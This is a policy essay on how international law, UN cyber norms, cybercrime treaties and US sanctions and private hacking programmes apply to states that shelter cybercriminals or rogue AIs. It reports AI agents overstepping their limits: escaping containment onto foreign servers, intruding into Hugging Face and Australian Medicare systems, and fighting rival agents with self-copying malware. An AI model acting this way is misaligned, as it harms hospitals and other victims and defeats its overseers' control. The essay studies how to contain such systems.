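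The state where the AI began may still be responsible. Buchan would hold a state responsible if it planted malware in a nuclear facility and a technician accidentally released it onto the internet, even if the state had tried to contain it, because an escape was foreseeable. By that reasoning, an intelligence agency that lost control of a hacking AI would remain responsible for damage the AI did from servers in other countries, because the agency had decided to build and release it.

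An AI that escaped from a private company would be a different case, because a company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Just Security suggests that states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory, and that this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. If the duty includes prevention, a country that knew about repeated escapes and required no safeguards could be in breach. A prompt shutdown might be enough if states only have to stop known operations, even after an intrusion like the one OpenAI's models made in Australia.

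The country where the AI is running could object that due diligence concerns wrongful acts, which an AI can't commit. The UN norm's reference to "internationally wrongful acts" gives this objection some support. *Corfu Channel* is a good reply. A naval mine also does its harm with nobody at the controls, and the court held Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines. It based that responsibility on Albania's knowledge of a danger to other states. No court has applied this reasoning to an AI.

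Mistaking a rogue AI for an ordinary gang is therefore a weak excuse for a host state, because the state still knows about the harm, and that knowledge can trigger the duty. The mistake might affect which measures are reasonable, since ordering the arrest of a supposed gang leader would not stop an AI. Once another country supplied credible evidence that the attacker was a rogue AI, the host would have to consider disconnecting the machines it runs on.

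A host state that tries but fails to stop the AI may have met its duty of due diligence. It could also plead force majeure under Article 23 if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. The expense of a shutdown would not be enough. A state cannot rely on this plea if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk, which would probably exclude a government that knowingly offered the AI shelter.

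A government that gave a rogue AI targets in return for stolen secrets would start to look like the AI's user. A victim could then attribute the government officials' own decisions to the state, without having to decide whether an AI can take instructions in the legal sense.

### What a victim may lawfully do

A victim state can always protest, expel diplomats or refuse voluntary cooperation. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion, and a state can take them without proving that the host state broke the law. Sanctions often count as retorsion too, provided they don't breach a treaty or another obligation. According to Chatham House, governments had made many public accusations of state hacking by March 2026, but none had explicitly tied its accusation to a breach of international law. Not alleging a breach keeps governments' options open but makes it harder to build a legal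 claim.

Courts and the UN Security Council offer little help against an uncooperative host state. A state has to consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and much of the evidence may come from intelligence that the victim won't reveal. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that described North Korea's hacking in detail and would have tightened sanctions on the country.

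Countermeasures go further than retorsion. They are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a victim may use to make a responsible state comply, such as disabling servers on its territory. In the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conditions are strict:

- The victim may act only against a state that has breached an obligation to it. If it has blamed the wrong state, the response is itself unlawful.
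- It must first ask the host to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- As far as possible, the victim must be able to resume its normal obligations afterwards, and it must stop once the host complies.

Countermeasures require a prior breach, so the dispute over due diligence matters in practice. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of the duty can justify countermeasures, so they could respond to a host state that knowingly lets a gang or a rogue AI keep operating. The United States and Britain can't easily use that argument while denying that the duty is law. But a state that doesn't regard quiet intrusions as violations of sovereignty may not think it needs a justification for entering a foreign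 server, though disabling the server could still breach other rules.

Lawyers also disagree about whom the victim may target. Some think it may act directly against the hackers, because this does the police work the host neglected. For a rogue AI, that could mean deleting the copy on a foreign server. Deletion is permanent, but the victim could still go back to respecting the host's networks afterwards.

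A host state that cooperates as well as it can has breached no obligation, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it. The victim might plead necessity in that situation, or when nobody can attribute the attack. Under Article 25, its action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The action must not seriously impair the essential interests of other states, and the victim must not have contributed to the emergency. Several European states, the European Union and Japan accept that the plea can apply in cyberspace.

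Remotely shutting down one data centre might qualify if a rogue AI there was about to disable hospitals and its host could not act in time. If the host could disconnect the machines after a phone call, the intrusion would not be the only way to stop the AI. Vermeer's proposal to disrupt most of the internet would seriously harm many uninvolved countries, and nuclear explosions to disable electronics would also involve force. A government that had built the AI itself would probably lose the plea because it had contributed to the emergency.

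Bombing a data centre needs a different legal basis, normally self-defence against an armed attack. Courts judge an attack by its scale and effects, not the weapon used, so a cyber operation that killed many people could qualify, but most ransomware and espionage would not. The United States and some other countries argue that a victim may use necessary and proportionate force against a non-state attacker when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Opponents reply that force on another state's territory is lawful only if the attack is attributable to that state, because otherwise a country could be bombed for being unable to stop attackers.

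The "unwilling or unable" doctrine developed for human groups, and it is unclear whether a rogue AI with no operator can commit an armed attack. Treating unwilling and unable states alike would also be unwise when trying to contain an AI, because an airstrike could turn a host state that wants help into an enemy while copies of the AI survived elsewhere.

Under *Corfu Channel*, being the victim doesn't excuse every form of self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The court made Albania pay for the damage and the deaths, but also held that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

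## The United Nations norms and the Cybercrime Convention

A victim state would normally rather have the host state's help than act on foreign territory without permission. Two UN instruments set out when a host should help. The first is a list of eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The second is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a treaty that would require police and prosecutors in its member countries to assist each other.

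### Four norms that concern host states

Experts from 20 governments agreed on the norms in 2015, and another expert group added guidance on each in 2021. Seven of the norms have little to do with sheltering hackers. Under those seven, states should cooperate on stability, weigh all the relevant information about an incident, respect human rights, protect their own critical infrastructure, secure supply chains, report software flaws and not interfere with each other's computer emergency response teams.

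The other four bear directly on host states. ICT stands for information and communications technology.

| Norm | What it asks | Words that leave room for inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Territory (c) | States "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" using ICT | "knowingly", "internationally wrongful" |
| Crime (d) | States should consider how best to exchange information, assist each other, prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICT, and cooperate in other ways. They may need to consider whether new measures are necessary | "consider" |
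| Critical infrastructure (f) | A state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public | "knowingly support", "intentionally" |
| Requests for help (h) | States should respond to appropriate requests from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also respond to appropriate requests to reduce such attacks from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty | "appropriate", "due regard for sovereignty" |

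All four norms use "should", so ignoring them does not in itself break the law. A state can also use the qualifying words to claim that it is following them. A government can say it did not know about the hacking, and under the 2021 guidance it is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. Once another state notifies it in good faith, it should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable, feasible steps, but acknowledging the notice doesn't mean accepting its claims.

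A government can satisfy the norm on crime by considering cooperation and then declining it. The norm on critical infrastructure forbids knowing support, and leaving a gang alone does not clearly count as support. The norm on requests covers only attacks on critical infrastructure, which would include a hospital but perhaps not an AI company such as Hugging Face.

### Nobody to judge a breach

No UN body decides whether a state has followed the norms. At a July meeting on cyber threats, Oman asked for a tool to tell whether states are complying, according to the UN transcript *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Netherlands suggested voluntary self-reporting in the debate on norms, according to a second UN transcript. Self-reporting could help governments that want to improve, but a state that protects hackers would be unlikely to report doing so.

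A dispute over Russia at the same session shows why a neutral judge would be useful. In its *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026), the European Union complained that states use hackers they tolerate as deniable proxies, contrary to the norm on territory. Russia replied that its accusers had produced no evidence and had not used the UN's directory of contact points. France and Germany said they had gone through the appropriate channels, and other governments had to decide whom to believe.

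Cuba argued that voluntary norms depend on political will and that states need a binding agreement with permanent monitoring. Ukraine answered that the UN Charter is binding and that Russia violates it anyway.

Ukraine is right that a binding text doesn't guarantee compliance, but monitoring could help even if the norms stayed voluntary. In the tolerance calculation, a credible finding would raise p, the chance of a penalty, because hesitant governments would no longer have to rely on an accuser's secret intelligence. However, states that expect to be accused would have to agree to the monitoring.

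Poor countries have a more sympathetic reason for inaction. Cuba said developing countries often can't tell when someone is using their networks to attack others. Vanuatu wanted states to discuss how much diligence is reasonable at different levels of development. Their concern is fair, and technical help would address it.

### A permanent forum where any state can say no

A UN working group open to all states adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, notes that the group's work took four years and produced the UN's first permanent mechanism on cybersecurity.

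The report also said that AI models had made malicious activity easier, for instance by generating malware and deepfakes, and that states should keep AI systems and their training data secure. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the United States and Israel opposed detailed work on these threats, arguing that it was outside the group's mandate.

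The permanent successor is the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that its consensus rule gives every state a de facto veto. A single government can also keep out a company or research group without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. Estonia objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the EU says supports Russian hacking operations. Italy said its statement had benefited from contributions by four organisations that Russia had objected to.

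States have continued their old disagreement about new rules in this forum. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. The United States said a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others. Pacific island states wanted everyone to implement the existing norms first.

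OpenAI admitted on the second day of the session that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the debate on threats, most speakers who raised AI still described it as a tool for malicious people. South Korea said advanced models had changed the threat since the 2025 report and asked for deeper discussion. France wanted to examine how the voluntary norms apply to AI.

China went further and called for new norms on the most advanced models and global standards for testing them. It criticised governance by private companies and small groups of countries. Israel and New Zealand warned against duplicating other UN work on AI.

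Brazil defended the current norms by saying they have lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies. This largely holds for a host state's role, since a government can ignore a complaint about an AI just as it ignores one about a gang. But the norm on territory covers only internationally wrongful acts, and harm from a rogue AI may not qualify. EU Cyber Direct warns that AI autonomy strains norms written for conduct under human control.

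The Mechanism's two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One covers specific security problems and the other technical assistance. They can bring in experts and discuss realistic scenarios, but have no authority to settle disputes.

### What the Cybercrime Convention would require

In 2019, Russia started the process that led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The treaty's members must outlaw eleven kinds of conduct. Several concern hacking, including illegal access to computers, interference with data or systems, and supplying tools for such crimes. The rest include online fraud, child sexual abuse material and money laundering.

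The rules on electronic evidence apply to many more crimes than these offences. Members must give their authorities the power to make companies preserve and hand over data, and to search and seize computers. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each member must provide a contact point available day and night.

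Extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A state may refuse to extradite its own citizens, but it must then put the case before its own prosecutors if the other state asks. This might achieve little. In the REvil case, for example, Russia prosecuted some of the gang's members, but for card fraud rather than the ransomware attacks on foreign companies.

A state can refuse other legal assistance if the request conflicts with its own law, or if it suspects that the real purpose is to punish someone for their politics, religion or ethnic origin. It can also refuse if it judges that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It has to give reasons, but a government that uses hackers as spies could cite its security.

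Unlike the voluntary norms, the treaty lets states take disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins.

The convention gained more than 70 signatories, including Russia, China, Britain and the European Union, at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. A state that signs is obliged to answer requests under the convention only after it ratifies and the convention takes effect, which happens 90 days after the 40th ratification.

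The convention could be in force by early December 2026 only if that ratification came by early September, less than 11 months after the signing ceremony. The UN convention against organised crime, which had the same threshold and waiting period, entered into force almost three years after its signing ceremony. It is therefore very unlikely that a victim state can rely on the Cybercrime Convention yet.

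### The Budapest Convention and the human rights dispute

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already serves much of the same purpose. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most European countries. Russia and China have not joined, so Western police cannot use the treaty to require help from the two countries that most worry their governments as hosts of cybercriminals.

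| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Since 2004 | After 40 ratifications and 90 days |
| **Membership** | Countries outside the Council of Europe generally need an invitation | Open to all states |
| **Help with electronic evidence** | For any criminal offence | For the treaty's offences and other serious crimes |
| **Main grounds for refusing legal assistance** | Political offences; harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests; conflict with domestic law; suspected persecution |
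| **Data stored abroad** | Police may access it without asking the host state if it is public or someone with authority to disclose it consents | No equivalent rule |

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology companies opposed the UN treaty. They worried most about its definition of serious crime. If a country punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison, that criticism counts as a serious crime under the treaty, and the country's police could ask another country for a dissident's messages. Protections such as court approval depend heavily on each country's own law. Critics also feared that prosecutors would charge good-faith security researchers with illegal access.

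Supporters point to a clause stating that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to remove the clause during the negotiations and lost the vote 102 to 23. Supporters also note that a government can refuse a request that looks like persecution, and that the Budapest Convention has no four-year threshold.

These replies are only partly convincing. The Budapest Convention covers more crimes, but its existing parties have a say in who joins. A right to refuse protects a dissident only if the government holding the data exercises that right, and an authoritarian ally might not.

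The right to refuse also makes the treaty less effective against state tolerance of cybercrime. A democracy needs wide discretion to refuse a request about a dissident, but a host state can use similar discretion to refuse one about a ransomware gang. Removing this discretion would make it easier to pursue gangs, but it would also put dissidents at greater risk.

### One request with a few hours to answer

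Suppose an AI on rented servers in state B is disabling hospitals in state A. At nine in the morning, A asks B to seize the servers by the afternoon. Assume both states are parties to the UN convention and that it has come into force.

Under the voluntary norms, A would send the servers' internet addresses through the UN's directory of contact points. B could then no longer claim ignorance. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, so the norm on requests for help would apply as well as the one on territory. But neither norm sets a deadline, so B could acknowledge the message, ask for more evidence hours later and still say it was following the norms.

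The convention would give A a legal claim. B's contact point could quickly have the hosting company preserve its data, but that would leave the AI running. To stop it, A would need to ask B to search for and seize evidence, or to seize equipment used in a crime. B might need a judge's approval for either. Such requests are usually slow. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies commonly took six to 24 months.

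Investigators who treat the servers as evidence may copy the data instead of taking the machines away, and that data could include the AI itself. Unless they also shut the servers down, the attack would continue and there would be another copy of the AI to guard.

A would also need a crime to investigate. The treaty's hacking offences require intent, so they would cover a criminal who launched the AI but might not cover a rogue AI with no human culprit. Australia faced a similar difficulty after OpenAI's model entered its Medicare systems. At nine in the morning, though, A would probably not know whether a person was behind the attack. It could open an investigation into unknown suspects and ask for help on that basis.

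If B was willing and well prepared, it could disconnect the servers that afternoon under its own law, and A would mainly need the convention to find out whom to call. The convention would help more if B was willing but disorganised, because it would have required B to create the legal powers and the contact point in advance. If B was unwilling, it could refuse by citing its essential interests. A could challenge the refusal, but arbitration would take far longer than the attack.

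The Budapest Convention would help slightly more if both states belonged to it. Someone with authority over the data could let A's police access it without B's involvement, but the police would not be entitled to disable the servers. A 2022 protocol adds a faster procedure for emergencies that endanger people's lives or safety, which would suit the hospital case. The protocol applies only between states that have ratified it, once it is in force.

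### Extending the norms to autonomous agents

Some proposals would apply the existing norms explicitly to states that use AI agents. The researchers who coined the term HACCA want governments to affirm that the norm against attacking critical infrastructure covers these systems. They also want civilian targets and nuclear command systems put off limits. Under their proposal, senior leaders would have to approve high-risk operations after seeing a written risk assessment.

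Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) propose similar red lines in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, and mention hospitals specifically. They want political leaders to approve high-risk uses so that the decision isn't left to military operators or dependent on an AI company's promises.

These rules could make a state less likely to lose control of its own cyberweapon. A written assessment would also make it harder for the state to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the damage. But intelligence agencies would presumably keep the assessments secret, so other states could not check them. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that international limits on such weapons would work only if backed by credible deterrence.

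Red lines of this kind do little about a host that leaves someone else's agent running. Proposals about hosting and payment services are more useful for that problem. The HACCA researchers want stronger identity checks on customers who rent computing power. Csernatoni and Pawlak want clear legal authority to cut hostile users off from computing, hosting and financial services. With that authority, a willing host might be able to act before identifying a human suspect.

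Verifiable digital identities for AI agents could help investigators find the people responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, or nearly 90 each on average. An identity system could link such accounts to their owners. It would help less against a criminal's agent or a rogue AI, which could use a stolen identity or avoid services that require identification.

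States could also clarify the norm on territory by agreeing that it covers serious harm from an AI even when nobody has shown that a state committed a wrongful act, and that a host should answer a detailed warning within hours. This would remove two easy excuses without requiring a treaty. It might also be easier to agree on than a twelfth norm, because the Pacific island states and the United States want to concentrate on the existing eleven. But a single objection in the Global Mechanism could block it.

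## American sanctions and licensed private hacking against protected groups

The UN's norms and its cybercrime treaty both leave host states plenty of room to refuse help. The United States has tried to discourage refusal through sanctions. Since August 2026 it has also been setting up a programme in which private companies would hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf, whether or not the host state agrees.

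### Sanctions on gangs and threats to governments

American sanctions on cybercrime usually target gangs and the companies that serve them, such as Evil Corp and the hosting firms Aeza and Media Land. The sanctions hurt Evil Corp, but both it and Aeza found ways around them. Such sanctions also do very little harm to the Russian government, so they give it little reason to stop sheltering these groups.

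In his March 2026 executive order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, Donald Trump accused foreign regimes of giving cybercriminals "willing or tacit state support". He told the secretary of state to demand that governments act against the gangs on their territory, and to make sure that countries that tolerate them face consequences. These could include less American aid, targeted sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit diplomats.

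Tolerance is enough to trigger these penalties, so Washington would not have to prove that a government controls the hackers. But the order names no country and sets no date for any penalty. An August White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), lists the March order among the administration's actions against online crime but includes no penalty against a host state. This suggests but does not prove that the administration had not yet penalized one.

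The threatened measures would also hurt some hosts far more than others. North Korea and Russia already face heavy sanctions and have little American trade or aid left to lose. Governments in South-East Asia have more to lose. Cambodia and Thailand, for example, export a great deal to the United States. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions suspicions that the two countries' ruling elites have ties to scam compounds or at least tacitly approve of them. But Thailand is an American ally and has cut off power to scam centres in Myanmar, so Washington may hesitate to punish it.

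According to CyberScoop, a Senate Intelligence Committee bill would direct the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence to designate countries as "state sponsors of ransomware" if their governments support ransomware schemes, for instance by giving the criminals a safe haven. The National Law Review compares the idea to the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which brings diplomatic and economic penalties. Another bill, the Cyber Deterrence and Response Act, would create new powers to designate and sanction foreign attackers. August Pfluger, a Republican congressman, introduced it on 25 November 2025, and Congress.wiki records no progress since then.

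The Senate committee's bill also names ransomware groups, including REvil, which had largely stopped operating. Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology thought the bill should have presented them as examples, because gangs change so often. A list of countries would not go out of date as quickly.

A designation would help most if it made penalties automatic. In the hypothetical example of a tolerant host, other states had a 50% chance of acting once they had established the facts. A law that required them to act would double the chance of a penalty, just enough to bring the host to the break-even point. In practice, the secretary of state would still decide whom to designate, and could spare a useful ally by never deciding. CEPA's commentator thinks governments have lacked the political will to impose consequences, and creating a new list would not give them that will.

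### Private hackers under federal orders

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a national security memorandum that sets up the hacking programme. The National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on organised crime, will run the programme. Only vetted American companies may take part, under contract to the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. Each department supplies one director, and the directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts.

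The companies could carry out surveillance operations, in which they would enter a foreign system without permission and collect information while trying to stay unnoticed. They could also carry out "effects" operations, in which they would disrupt or destroy systems or data. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company finds that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for instance by entering an American's computer, it must stop and report this. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

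A victim still can't directly hire a company to retaliate. But a participating company may sign commercial agreements with other businesses, use their information about attacks, and propose an operation to the government. If it earns money from the operations it proposes, it has a reason to present weak evidence as strong, and the directors will have to notice when it does.

The government had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the detailed procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them. It is therefore too early to judge the programme by its results. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) finds that the memorandum purports to shield companies from federal prosecution but not from civil lawsuits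 over collateral damage.

The White House appears to have changed its position during the year. Soon after it published a new cyber strategy in March, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, according to CyberScoop. By September he was defending the programme (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

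### A criminal group unless clear intelligence shows otherwise

Companies may target only a "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organization", a foreign group that commits cybercrime against American targets and is neither a branch of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" on a government's orders. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection "unless clear intelligence exists" to show one.

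The word "wholly" makes most protected gangs legitimate targets. A ransomware group that bribes the police and steals for its own profit can be targeted even if its protectors are well known. Evil Corp would probably have qualified before 2019 too, since Russian intelligence allegedly ordered only some of its attacks. CSIS therefore overstates the restriction when it describes the memorandum as forbidding action against state-associated groups. TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI blames for the Bybit theft, would be off limits if the intelligence tying it to the state is clear, so the programme may have to leave alone the hackers who steal the most cryptocurrency.

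The presumption also allows attacks on groups whose status is unknown. Suppose American analysts see a 40 per cent chance that a foreign government runs a group completely, but have no clear intelligence either way. Under the memorandum, the group counts as criminal and the directors may approve an attack on it. A cautious rule would make them wait until they knew more.

Uncertain attribution exposes hackers here, although it usually protects them because governments hesitate to penalise another state on weak evidence. The law firm Steptoe points out that Russia keeps its ties with hackers ambiguous to avoid leaving clear intelligence of a state connection. The better a government hides its link to a proxy, the more likely American officials are to treat the proxy as an ordinary gang.

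This approach is fair in one sense, because it takes the host government's denials at face value. Moscow says it has nothing to do with ransomware groups, and it would have to give up that denial to stop an American operation by claiming a group as its own.

But the chance of a mistake would grow with the number of operations. As an invented example, suppose the directors approve 20 operations, each against a group that has a 10 per cent chance of being entirely state-run. On average, two of the targets would belong to a government. If the cases were independent, the chance of hitting at least one such target would be 88 per cent (1 – 0.9^20). Better intelligence that cut the risk to 2 per cent per operation would lower this to 33 per cent. The presumption doesn't oblige the directors to approve a doubtful operation, so the overall risk would depend heavily on how often they refuse.

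### If the group turns out to be a state proxy

A government might respond to an attack on its proxy by hacking the company responsible. It could also prosecute or sanction the company's employees, a risk that the law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Steptoe expects that retaliation could reach American businesses outside the programme. In Coker (2026), *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warns that damage to state-linked systems could lead to conflict between states.

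Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst who supports the programme, thinks these fears are overblown. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (Uren, 2026), he notes that the governments behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks ever, suffered no significant consequences. He also doubts that any government would complain if someone hacked criminals on its territory.

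WannaCry and NotPetya mostly show restraint by the victims of hostile states, so they are weaker evidence of how Russia or China would react to an American company hacking into a server their spies were using. Uren thinks good operational security can protect the private hackers, but Crowell & Moring warns that criminal cases could force companies to reveal their tools and staff in federal court.

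A company could also disrupt an American intelligence operation against the same hackers. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate to prevent this, and Uren expects the intelligence agencies to be careful because they want to protect their own work. The public text is less clear about what a company should do if it discovers mid-operation that its target belongs to a foreign government. All of its examples of when to stop involve American people and computers, though a classified annex may cover this case.

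### More gangs than the government can chase

Uren supports the programme mainly because the government has too few hackers. The FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, the National Security Agency concentrates on foreign intelligence, and the military's Cyber Command deals with matters related to war. He believes this leaves hundreds of gangs that nobody is trying to disrupt. Reported American losses to cyber-enabled crime rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.8 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures in Colorado Politics' *White House deploys private companies to help crack down on cybersecurity breaches* (2026). These totals don't show how much of the money went to foreign gangs.

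Private companies have done similar work before, with a court's permission. In 2020, according to Steptoe, Microsoft and Cyber Command eliminated 94 per cent of the servers used by Trickbot's network of hijacked computers. Trickbot rebuilt, as gangs often do after police takedowns, though even a gang that recovers loses income each time. The new programme could disrupt more gangs, more often, because the companies would not need a judge's order for every operation.

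Lower criminal income makes tolerance less attractive to the host, but the effect may be small. In the same invented example, the host gains 40 from the crime and saves 10 in enforcement costs, against an expected loss of 30. If American contractors halved the gang's business, the host's gain would fall to 20 and its total benefit from tolerance to 30. But its share of the damage would also halve, from 10 to 5, reducing its expected loss to 25, so it would still prefer to leave the gang alone. The hacking would protect victims directly but do little to persuade the host.

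Critics doubt that companies can choose the right targets. Nick Carr of Microsoft, who led its cybercrime and ransomware intelligence team for almost four years, told Coker's readers in a public post that few organisations can repeatedly attribute criminal attacks correctly. He wrote that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents", but thought the programme could include better checks. Criminals also route attacks through other people's infected machines, so a contractor might disable a hospital's server along with the gang's software. CSIS warns that separating criminals from state hackers can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

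Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argues in an essay for Aspen Digital that the government should do the hacking itself, through more police operations like the one against LockBit and a dedicated military cyber force. This would keep responsibility with public officials, but recruiting and training such a force would take years. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and giving companies a list of approved targets. That seems the better way to begin, because the government can return money seized by mistake, while a company may not be able to restore a system it has destroyed.

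### How far the programme resembles privateering

Governments once issued letters of marque, which licensed private shipowners to attack enemy vessels. Trump administration officials and industry partners discussed whether privateering contracts could inspire private hacking against China, according to Government Executive (2025). In August 2025, Republican congressman David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive letters of marque for use against cybercriminals, but it has not left committee.

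| | Letters of marque | The 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | The Constitution gives the power to Congress | A presidential memorandum that relies on existing federal powers |
| **Permission** | A general licence to hunt enemy ships | Written approval for each operation |
| **Reward** | Captured ships and cargo | Payment terms still unsettled in October 2026 |
| **Bond** | $5,000 in 1776, or $10,000 for larger ships | Departments may require at least $1 million |
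| **Check afterwards** | A prize court ruled on each capture | No equivalent court |

Lynch sees the bond as a sign that the government is licensing privateers under another name. He notes that contractors often post bonds to guarantee that they will deliver what the government has bought, but this one would be meant to control how a company uses force. Congress demanded bonds from privateers for the same reason in 1776 and 1812. He concludes that Trump has used a memorandum to do something Congress declined to write into law.

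The bond alone is weak evidence, especially since the departments don't have to require it. As Lynch acknowledges, the companies are more like ordinary contractors because each operation needs approval and they receive no prizes. His better argument is that approving an operation beforehand doesn't amount to supervising it. The company itself decides whether its attack is about to cause deaths, and then has to report itself.

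The lack of a prize court may matter more than the bond. A neutral shipowner could ask a prize court to return a vessel that a privateer had wrongly seized. A foreign company that lost its servers to a mistaken attack would have no comparable court, and might not learn who had attacked it.

### Copies of the programme and charges of sponsorship

Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that the American policy could become a model for other countries. It notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians and their resources for national defence 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. The timing is poor evidence of imitation, because governments rarely draft such a law in 16 days and China already has a large network of private hacking suppliers.

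A more serious risk is that other countries will copy the presumption. Russia could license companies to attack foreign "criminals", put Ukrainian volunteer hackers or an American security firm in that category, and presume that these targets had no government ties. The United States would find it awkward to object to a rule it used itself.

Other states could reasonably call the American programme state sponsorship. A company that hacks on written federal instructions is at the "state-ordered" level of Healey's spectrum, which involves the state more than Russia's tolerance of most ransomware gangs does. The United States can answer that it is attacking thieves, that it has published the rules and that it forbids its directors to approve deadly operations. These are important differences from a gang that extorts hospitals, but a host state could still complain that foreigners broke into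 computers on its territory. Because the government insists on controlling the companies, it would also find it hard to disown their mistakes.

More public reporting would strengthen the American response. The directors must report to only two White House officials, once a year, starting by February 2027. Uren supports the programme but wants more oversight of what it achieves and who pays for it.

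### Contractors with AI agents

Nothing in the public memorandum prevents companies from using AI agents, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes. The administration's March strategy promised to adopt such agents for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The FBI's September strategy allows agentic AI subject to human review and legal controls, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

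Written approval would mean less with agents, because the directors would approve a plan but the agent would choose many of the steps later, based on what it found. A contractor's agent as fast as the Cairn agents, which needed about 11 minutes to exploit an unknown flaw, could follow a gang's connections into a government network before a supervisor noticed.

Several contractors could also send agents after the same gang. Uren's newsletter reports Anthropic's finding that agents with identical tasks consistently fought each other. They locked rival accounts, disabled competing processes and released malware that copied itself. If that happened on a foreign network, the host country would see an American attack spreading in ways no American official had approved.

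Just Security's proposed safeguards include tests on simulated networks, live monitoring, tamper-proof records and a way to shut an agent down. It also proposes a narrower set of targets and reports to Congress when an agent exceeds its limits. These measures would help while the company controlled the machines the agent ran on. If an agent escaped to servers in Russia, Washington would need Russia's help just after the agent had attacked Russian networks, and to get that help it would have to admit where the agent came from.

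The programme might not cover a rogue AI that a foreign state was sheltering, because its targets have to be foreign "groups" and software that nobody controls may not be one. If the AI posed as a criminal gang, the directors could approve an attack on its servers in good faith. Once they learned that it was an AI, they might need a different legal basis to continue.

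## US–China talks and the proposal to blacklist lax states

Hacking into a foreign server is a risky substitute for getting the host government to switch it off. Help from the American and Chinese governments would matter most, because their countries hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. By early December they had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither leader had publicly promised to shut down a harmful AI in his own country that was attacking the other's.

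### A plan without a text in Beijing

After Trump visited Beijing in May, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026).

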